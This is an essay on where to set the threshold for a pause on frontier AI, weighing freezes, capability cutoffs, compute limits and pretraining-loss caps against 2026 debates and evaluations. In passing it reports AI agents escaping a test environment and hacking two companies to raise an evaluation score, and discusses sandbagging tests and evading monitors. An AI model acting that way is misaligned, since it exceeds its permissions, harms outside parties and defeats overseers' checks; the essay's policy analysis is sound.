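# Choosing a threshold for pausing frontier AI: time to danger compared with freezes, capability cutoffs and compute limits

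## What a pause threshold is and what it has to do

A pause on frontier AI is a proposed law, treaty or agreement among companies that would stop developers from building more capable AI systems for a time. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, whether a company sells access to them or keeps them for its own use. Any pause needs a pause threshold, which is the limit developers may not cross while the pause is in force. Advocates have proposed very different thresholds, including the capability of today's best models, the first model that could help make a biological weapon, a number of chips, and an amount of computation.

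They agree more closely that the threshold should keep AI below the danger level, which is the capability at which an AI could take control from humans or let individuals carry out mass-casualty attacks. But developers use several ingredients to approach that level, and the threshold could be set at a different place for each.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a large mathematical function, and its weights are the billions or trillions of adjustable numbers inside it. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, has it predict each next fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The error that remains on unseen text is the pretraining loss. Pretraining takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

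A pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens the behavior that led to success, such as writing code that passes its tests. They can also improve a finished model's answers by having it reason at length first. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) pointed out that this is awkward for regulators, because laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that capability came from bigger pretraining, while companies were already turning to reasoning methods as well.

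The Substack writer felipecalerof says in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that the final training run uses only about 10% of the computation that companies devote to research and development. Much of the rest goes to experiments, through which developers raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability they get from a given amount of computation.

AI now does some of this work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. Code shipped is a loose measure of research progress, but the direction is clear enough. The end point is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI with little or no human help.

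### How others catch up

A group that has never trained a frontier model can still get much of a frontier model's capability. The easiest way is to download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights. Anyone with enough chips can run it, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if a free model steadily trails the frontier by four months, any dangerous ability developed at the frontier reaches every terrorist and rogue state four months later.

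The weights of a closed model are files on a server, so a thief who takes them gets an exact copy of the model without paying for the training run.

Distillation is training a model on another model's outputs. A competitor sends a strong model many questions, records the answers, and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. This takes only ordinary customer access, not a break-in, so it is hard to stop while the strong model is on sale. Anthropic has called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted, but denies that it ever sought a ban on open weights.

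These routes matter for a pause because they determine the starting level, meaning the most capable models and methods a rule-breaking team could start from. A rule that only forbids new training doesn't lower that level, but it does stop it from rising. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives this as a reason for the United States to slow down even if it does so alone, since Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

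Algorithmic methods are harder to contain than chips. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) argues that algorithmic research is difficult to monitor, so any chips that escape a restriction can do more as methods improve. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

### Pausing and pacing

A pause stops development at a set threshold, while pacing slows progress toward it. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating the time at which AIs "above a specified capability level" appear within a jurisdiction. One of its pacing instruments, a government order that companies spend a minimum share of their computation on serving outside customers, becomes a pause if the share is high enough. At 70%, companies can continue research with the remaining computation, but at 100%, frontier training stops. The group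 regards this full stop as a stopgap until measures that allow training to resume are ready.

For felipecalerof, too, pausing and slowing differ only in degree, and the best policy may be to slow down, pause for a while, then move on slowly. On this account, a short, early pause works badly because it creates an overhang. Chips get cheaper and methods improve while models are held back, so capabilities jump when the pause is lifted. If the pause ends before AI reaches the stretch where safety work is most productive, it adds no time to that stretch and may shorten it.

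Pacing still requires a threshold, because someone has to set the level above which the slow rules apply. A threshold also does not settle when to start again. Carlsmith separates "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", in which some authority approves the next step once it is safe enough. Green-lighting is harder to arrange between rival countries, because joint safety evaluations might require them to share algorithms and other secrets.

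### The argument in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He later added, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

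*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, came out a week after that disclosure. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not call for a slowdown yet or specify a threshold for starting one.

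In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for capabilities to improve more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a more capable swarm with the failings of OpenAI's agents could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But he wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states getting there first. He proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

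In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the company now winning the race should not set its speed. Mowshowitz (2026), writing from the more cautious side in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that even Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate". The White House has preferred persuasion. On September 29, six AI companies joined President Trump in signing an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

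Others think a pause would be a mistake even if the dangers are real. Leicht makes the fullest case for this in *Press Play To Continue*, published in March 2026 after two members of Congress proposed a moratorium on building data centres. Leicht thinks the present situation is unusually favourable, because chips still limit progress, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain, and that a pause would put all of this at risk. Leicht also argues that the pause most likely to pass is a domestic one with the treaty left for later, and that chips, money and talent would then regroup in another country under worse stewardship. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply, disputes much of this and argues that Leicht implicitly assumes pausing amounts to drawing a new AI future at random. In a later ChinaTalk interview, *How AI Becomes a Political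 Crisis*, Leicht argues that a coordinated slowdown might work where a pause would not.

An older objection is that safety researchers would make little progress during a pause. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety research is almost inseparable from capability research, and that safety work before 2020 went poorly because researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. Amodei accepts a similar objection to the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, but thinks it no longer holds because current models give researchers plenty to study. Carlsmith replies to opponents of restraint that if humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, refusing to prepare for a slowdown amounts to planning to die in them.

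Leicht's argument is mostly about whom a pause would bind, and much less about where to set the threshold. But if Leicht is right that a pause without a treaty is worse than none, the threshold has to be one that foreign governments can check.

### Five candidates

- A freeze holds developers at the level of capability already reached when the pause begins.
- A capability cutoff stops them at a named dangerous ability, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon.
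- A per-run cap limits the total computation that may go into training one model, for example 10^27 FLOP.
- A chip-holding cap limits how many AI chips one owner or site may have.
- A time-to-danger standard works backwards from the danger level. It permits only what would still leave a skilled, well-resourced team a set time, perhaps two or three years, away from that level.

The last of these is the most recent to be proposed as a pause threshold. A September 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, argued for it on the ground that each new model shortens the time to the next. The post added that the authority running the pause should be able to change the threshold. It calls the interval "breakout time", a term from nuclear diplomacy that Miles Brundage brought into the discussion of AI oversight in June 2025, in *Iran and the opportunities and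 limits of an “IAEA for AI”*.

A government can use more than one threshold. For instance, felipecalerof would limit the computation that companies use for research and keep a per-run cap as a backstop.

### Six tests

A threshold should, first of all, track danger. Ideally, everything below it is safe and everything above it is not, but most thresholds that a regulator can measure are proxies for danger, and how well they track it changes over time. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, but felipecalerof points out that a FLOP spent on frontier research carries a very different risk from one spent in a small startup.

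Before a training run starts, a company can calculate how much computation it will take, and so whether it will cross a compute limit, but it has no comparable way to calculate whether the model's abilities will cross a capability cutoff. The AI Futures Project wants companies to keep contingency plans for a run that "ends up more capable than expected". By the time a test reveals a forbidden ability, the weights are already on a server where someone might steal them.

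Outsiders also have to be able to check compliance, which is easier when the limit is on something physical. The 2026 paper *Is a pause enforceable?* estimates that enforcement breaks down at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip). A pause therefore looks enforceable only as long as a forbidden training run needs more chips than that. The estimate assumes that nobody is hiding chips. Concealment could raise the breakdown point, while more efficient algorithms narrow the margin by reducing the number of chips a run needs.

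Companies might also try to game a threshold. A company facing a limit on capability might train its models to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by retraining a model on the tested tasks and by having automated auditors search the company's research for signs of it. Companies could get around limits on computation in other ways, such as generating training data in bulk before the rule takes effect.

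A threshold can do well on all of that and still leave no time to react. If inspectors visit every three months and a violator needs six weeks to get from the permitted level to the danger level, the violator can reach the danger level before the inspectors return.

The remaining test of a threshold is how much useful AI it gives up. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and anyone who thinks there is even a modest chance of that has to consider the lives that could be lost to delay. The loss depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Under the AI Futures Project's version of a pause, companies keep selling the models they have. A moratorium on data centres would also affect specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. felipecalerof considers such systems valuable and not very risky. A threshold set below today's best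 models would take away tools that people already use.

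## Freezing AI at its present level

The best-known call for a freeze is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published in March 2023. It asked developers to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model and the strongest commercially available. The letter did not define "more powerful", and no major developer stopped.

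The letter also left open whether less advanced developers could catch up to GPT-4, a question that the terms of any freeze must settle. OpenAI had reached that level and its rivals had not, so a rival could read the letter as permission to keep training until it matched GPT-4.

### Standing still or catching up

A standstill requires every company to stop where it is, while a catch-up freeze lets companies with weaker models continue until they match the strongest existing model.

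The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmark tests into one number. The table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores up to December 2025. If a freeze had begun then, developers would have entered it with models of unequal capability. Google DeepMind's best model scored 154, OpenAI's 152, Anthropic's 150 and xAI's 147. The best Chinese models, from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, scored about 145, a level OpenAI had passed in April. Meta's best model scored 133.

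A freeze would have kept everyone at those scores. This benefits the leading company, which stays ahead without paying for the next model. It disadvantages Meta and keeps Chinese companies behind American ones, which gives the Chinese government little reason to sign.

A catch-up freeze favours the companies behind the leader, which can keep spending to reach 154 while the leader has to stay where it is. Customers would probably gain too, since companies with equally good models have to compete on price. But the number of teams at the frontier could grow from two or three to seven or more. Each new team would have another set of frontier weights that could be stolen, and staff who know how to take the next step if the pause breaks down. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek also publish the weights of models close to their best. If they kept doing so, anyone could eventually start from a model at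 the frontier.

A catch-up freeze is also harder to police than a standstill. Any large training run violates a standstill, but under a catch-up freeze inspectors have to work out whether a run will stop at the capability limit or exceed it.

### Which frontier?

Both variants assume that people know where the frontier is. In late 2026, outsiders mostly don't, because the strongest models are internal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's chart of its own progress, which includes an unreleased model ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model.

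If the limit is set at the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's internal model exceeds it from the first day. OpenAI would have to delete that model, or lock it away and prove that nobody uses it for research, which would be a rollback rather than a freeze. Setting the limit at the internal model's level would require OpenAI to give up nothing, but the public has never seen a model at that level, and a catch-up freeze would allow every rival to train up to it.

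Rivals would also need to know when to stop, and companies guard that information closely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could speed up other developers. An authority running a catch-up freeze would face the same problem, because a precise description of the leader's level helps others reach it.

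A freeze also needs a rule on whether developers may finish models that are partway through training, since those models have no settled level. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company paused training of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

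### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

A catch-up freeze needs a number that companies can compare. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, to compare models and set shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do this for every token in a long test text (a token is a word or a fragment of one), take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

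loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

This average is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of 0.99, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69.

Pachocki thinks this one number matters so much because he believes a model's intelligence comes from the simple process of training it to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a huge body of data. On this view, most of the other techniques developers use only harness that intelligence, and better prediction should bring new abilities whether humans or AIs did the research behind it.

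OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. By the formula above, a model in that range gives the correct next token a typical probability of one half, though I know of no reason to think one half is special.

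*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki admits that he does not know what those abilities will be and adds that developers may not be testing for them yet. This uncertainty is the reason for the proposed "common limits", which would be based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to today's monitors, which look for misbehavior in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The 0.68–0.70 window is a forecast, not the proposed limit, and OpenAI employees who defended the essay said it was not a specific proposal. A limit at today's lowest loss would be a freeze, while a limit at 0.70 would leave room for another step.

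*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Different companies' losses are hard to compare. Loss is also far removed from any test of a particular danger, so a regulator can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can help design a virus. It leaves out progress made after pretraining. Finally, nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so nobody knows how much improvement is left.

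### How fast the loss is falling

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

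The size of the jump depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

The cause is also disputed. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would explain a sudden drop without a lasting change of pace. It also fits Mowshowitz's observation that loss in OpenAI's data hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

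Techkoll reports no matching acceleration in capability scores in early 2026, on either Epoch's index or METR's own. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, so a model that reasons better over thousands of tokens can do better on tests while its loss barely moves. A regulator watching loss in 2026 would therefore have seen a sharp acceleration that did not appear in capability scores, which kept rising at their usual rate.

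### Comparing companies and catching cheats

Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a page of code equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 760 for each. The loss is 0.76 for a model that splits the page into 1,000 tokens but 0.63 for one that splits it into 1,200, so the second appears to be past Pachocki's window although it predicts the page no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI employees quickly said that adjusting is easy. Davidmanheim argues that rivals shouldn't have to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair to them.

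Even with a common unit, companies would need a common text, because each tests on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared test set. That would help, but a company whose training data happened to resemble the test set would look more capable than it was. Patel and Han (2026) had this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* when they compared models trained on different data, so they replaced loss on a fixed text with benchmark scores.

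Companies could also cheat a limit that forbids low loss. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its loss is infinite and the limit always allows it. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones. Changes made in good faith, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, could also make it unclear what counts as cheating. Davidmanheim still thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures.

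Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project assess the simplest version of the limit, a freeze in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They call it "good, but less good than other pacing proposals". Their main worry is an overhang of unused training methods, which a thief or a company that broke the agreement could exploit. They add that most ways of slowing AI have this drawback, and that an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. They would like the limit much more if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. They also want a third party to adjudicate, which Pachocki did not specify.

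In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman rejects pacing AI by limiting what models can do, because such limits let AI research continue. This is a more serious objection to freezes in general than disagreement over how to measure capabilities, since it would apply even if everyone agreed on a perfect measure.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes them, loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, companies can shift the number by changing how they train or test, and a cap would push development toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous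 path." Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) cites another of Anthropic's points, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

To support the point about reinforcement learning, Kaplan cites pairs of models with similar losses but very different scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that this version adds many private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The public index is therefore a useful check on Kaplan's examples.

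| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024) | as above | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | as above | 140 | 142 |

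Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for GPT-4o (118 to 131) and o3 (144 to 149) don't overlap, although the two models have almost the same loss. A limit at 0.90 would have allowed GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but forbidden GPT-4.5, which is less capable than o1 or o3.

Even a freeze would have to cover post-training, because companies could otherwise keep improving the pretrained models they already have. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build something smarter despite a cap on loss. They still want that cap, but see this risk as a reason to add further limits.

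The Epoch index might make a better line, because it covers post-training and every company's models are scored on many of the same benchmarks. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains how it works. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Epoch fits all these values together from a large table of results.

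Lewis objects that the curve's assumed shape determines the measured distances between models. The index can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. This is a serious problem for limiting the speed of progress. It matters less for a freeze, which only requires knowing whether a new model is better than the one that sets the limit.

The uncertainty ranges are a bigger problem for a freeze. Epoch put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 at 152 in December, with a range of 149 to 157 for the newer model. If the freeze had been set at GPT-5's level, the index could not have shown that releasing GPT-5.2 broke the rule. Scores also depend on how long a model may reason, so the rule would have to set a limit. Epoch's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, allows it 64,000 tokens of thinking. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities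 are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Kaplan proposes using several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan also raises the idea of evaluators inside the companies and independent testers, neither of which OpenAI's essays mention. This approach is probably the right direction for a catch-up freeze, but it loses much of the simplicity that makes a freeze attractive.

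### The case for stopping here

That simplicity helps a lot in a negotiation. Governments and companies that distrust each other could argue for months over whether a limit should be 0.70 or 0.72. The present level is an obvious place to settle because it is the only limit nobody has to invent. A standstill doesn't even require a score. Given the uncertainty and the size of the risk, Davidmanheim recommends first stopping all training until developers have agreed on rules.

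The case for a freeze is stronger because nobody knows what future models will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for halting AI development, observed in response to OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If so, any threshold above the present level would allow models with unknown abilities. Today's public models are more familiar, since millions of people have used them and researchers have studied their failures. That experience doesn't extend to internal models, so this argument favours freezing at the level of the most capable public models.

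A freeze also lets users keep the tools they have. They lose only future improvements, which they do not yet rely on.

### A level fixed by the calendar

A freeze stops AI at its current level, regardless of how close that level is to danger. A lasting freeze at GPT-4 would have held models at about 126 on Epoch's index, and a freeze in December 2025 would have held them at 154. If the danger level is far above today's models, a freeze gives up years of useful and fairly safe progress. If the danger level is close, a freeze leaves almost no margin for cheating or mistakes, and the time needed to cross that margin shrinks as methods improve.

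Even a short delay before a freeze now makes a large difference to the level at which AI is frozen. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026, six months of negotiation would let loss fall by another 0.078, nearly the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A company that expected a freeze would have a strong reason to rush its next model through training before it began.

The date of a freeze also determines which company it leaves in the lead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread still running in 2026, traces how OpenAI sped up in 2024 and came to dominate the frontier, and how Anthropic sped up in late 2025 and took its place. A freeze could have protected either company's lead, depending on the month in which the talks finished.

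In September, Amodei estimated that AI could cause catastrophic damage in 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a freeze that started in December 2026 would stop AI a few months short of that point, but a freeze that took until the autumn of 2027 to negotiate could hold AI at a level already past it.

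## Stopping short of a dangerous capability

A capability cutoff lets developers carry on until one of their models shows a dangerous ability on an agreed list, regardless of when the talks finish. Testers check each new model against the list. If no model ever shows a listed ability, the pause never begins.

### Three versions

The most detailed scheme dates from 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps:

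1. Testers evaluate every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, meaning that it shows such an ability, its developer stops training it and stops work on similar models.
3. The developer or an auditor tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
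5. Developers resume once the model meets a safety threshold.

Besides stopping training, developers hold back the release of similar models, restrict access to those already released, and stop publishing related research. Nobody can restrict access to a model whose weights are public, so Alaga and Schuett want participants to keep frontier weights closed. They also suggest making it harder to restart than to stop, for example by requiring a model to pass tougher and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

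They describe four ways of running the scheme, through public pressure, a contract among developers, one auditor who tests every company's models, or a law. They think the common auditor is the most promising for now and that a law should eventually follow. But they don't specify how badly a model must do to fail or how alike two models must be to count as similar, so a developer can't tell whether it has to stop.

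AI companies already use capability cutoffs, though mostly to decide when a model needs safeguards rather than when to halt development. Such cutoffs are the most common type of threshold in companies' safety frameworks, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matches capabilities to specific safeguards, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does much the same with what it calls critical capability levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two levels each for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development.

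In all three frameworks, a company that has the required safeguards can keep going. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, and its customers can use the model. If a pause authority had set its pause threshold at the same level, the model would be illegal.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits. It covers precursors because it may be too late to enforce a ban by the time a test detects superintelligence. But a trait that appears well before superintelligence may also appear in systems that people use now. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) makes that complaint in its headline.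 If the magazine is right, the bill would act as a rollback, which is stricter than a freeze. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which would be a cutoff covering a single capability.

### Naming the harm

The main attraction of a cutoff is that it is defined by the ability people are afraid of, such as breaking into networks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that a model's capabilities are a better guide to its risk than the computation used to train it, and easier to evaluate than the risk itself. A cutoff also applies however a model gained the ability, whether through pretraining, reinforcement learning or a better set of tools. By contrast, a limit on pretraining loss would have missed most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3, as the last section showed.

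A capability cutoff forbids only the abilities on its list, so a developer could keep improving a system that predicts protein shapes, or a general assistant, as long as it did not acquire one of them. This probably makes a cutoff easier to agree on than a freeze, since nobody has to give up something they are already doing. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Supporters of conditional pauses add that a later stop gives safety researchers stronger models to study, and that a failed test may persuade governments that would not be persuaded by a forecast.

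Stopping short of a dangerous capability may also rule out useful ones, because frontier models are general. A model uses the same skill to find a security flaw whether the aim is to attack a hospital or to fix the flaw, so a strict cyber cutoff would take a good tool away from defenders. The Frontier Model Forum describes one way around this, the outcome-based threshold, for which it cites Meta's framework. Testers start from a particular disaster and ask whether the model makes it possible in a way that other tools don't. This is closer to what people care about, but testers have to judge a whole chain of events rather than one skill.

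Someone also has to decide how much ability is too much. Koessler and colleagues would begin with a tolerable level of risk, trace the ways a model could cause harm, and find the ability at which the risk becomes too high. Other industries already set numerical limits on risk. American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and British nuclear regulators call a public risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable. Those industries have long accident records to work from, which AI lacks. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, so they would use them alongside other considerations to help set the cutoff.

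### The model exists before the test

By the time a model fails a test, its weights already exist and someone could steal them. Alaga and Schuett concede that such a model might already be so dangerous that stopping the training run is not enough.

Testing has its own risks. To find out whether a model can do something terrible, testers have to try to make it do that. Alaga and Schuett compare this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a cybersecurity evaluation, without having been deployed.

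Defenders of cutoffs have two decent answers. First, most of the ways a model could do harm require someone to release it, so a failed test still gives early warning if the model is well guarded. Second, developers can test at intervals during training as well as after it, and stop a run when the dangerous ability begins to show, while the model is still weaker than the finished one would have been.

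The first answer has weakened since 2023. Companies now use their strongest models in their own research before releasing them, so an unreleased model can already be speeding up work on the next one. Testing during training is a better answer, but it depends on the ability appearing gradually and on a test that can detect it early. A regulator who wants to know before the run starts needs another measure, most obviously the amount of computation. Koessler and colleagues would use it as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look.

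The model may also change after the test, so that customers get a different version from the one auditors examined, as happened with GPT-4 in 2023. Alaga and Schuett suggest taking a digital fingerprint of the audited weights and having the company that supplies the computing power check that it still matches. This would detect a swapped model but not better tools added around the same model, so testers would have to repeat their work as the tools improve.

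### Tests that run out

A capability cutoff is only as reliable as the tests used to tell whether a model has reached it, and in 2026 evaluators have struggled to make those tests keep up with the models.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Testers record how long skilled people take to finish each of a large set of software tasks, then have a model try them. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with the range running from 5.3 to 66 hours. A 10-hour cutoff would fall inside both ranges, so a regulator could not have shown that either model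 was above or below it.

Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model was near the limit of what the test could measure. The test had few very long tasks, and for many of those, the figures for how long they take people were estimates rather than measurements.

By June, METR (2026) could not put an upper bound on what Claude Mythos 5 could do, even after running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, including some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. METR still thought that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the model chose poor measures of success on an open-ended task and sometimes misread subtle instructions. It had to base this judgment on trends, weaknesses it happened to see, and a little information from Anthropic.

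METR relied more heavily on Anthropic in the autumn. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, its primary evidence was background on earlier models and what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one staff member. METR supplemented this with its own tests over 10 business days. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, a restricted version of a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

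In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought METR, formerly ARC Evals, was the only organization able to audit every developer. Three years later, METR drafts a summary that Anthropic may review and edit before METR signs off. This arrangement is useful, but it gives METR far less power than an auditor who can order a company to stop.

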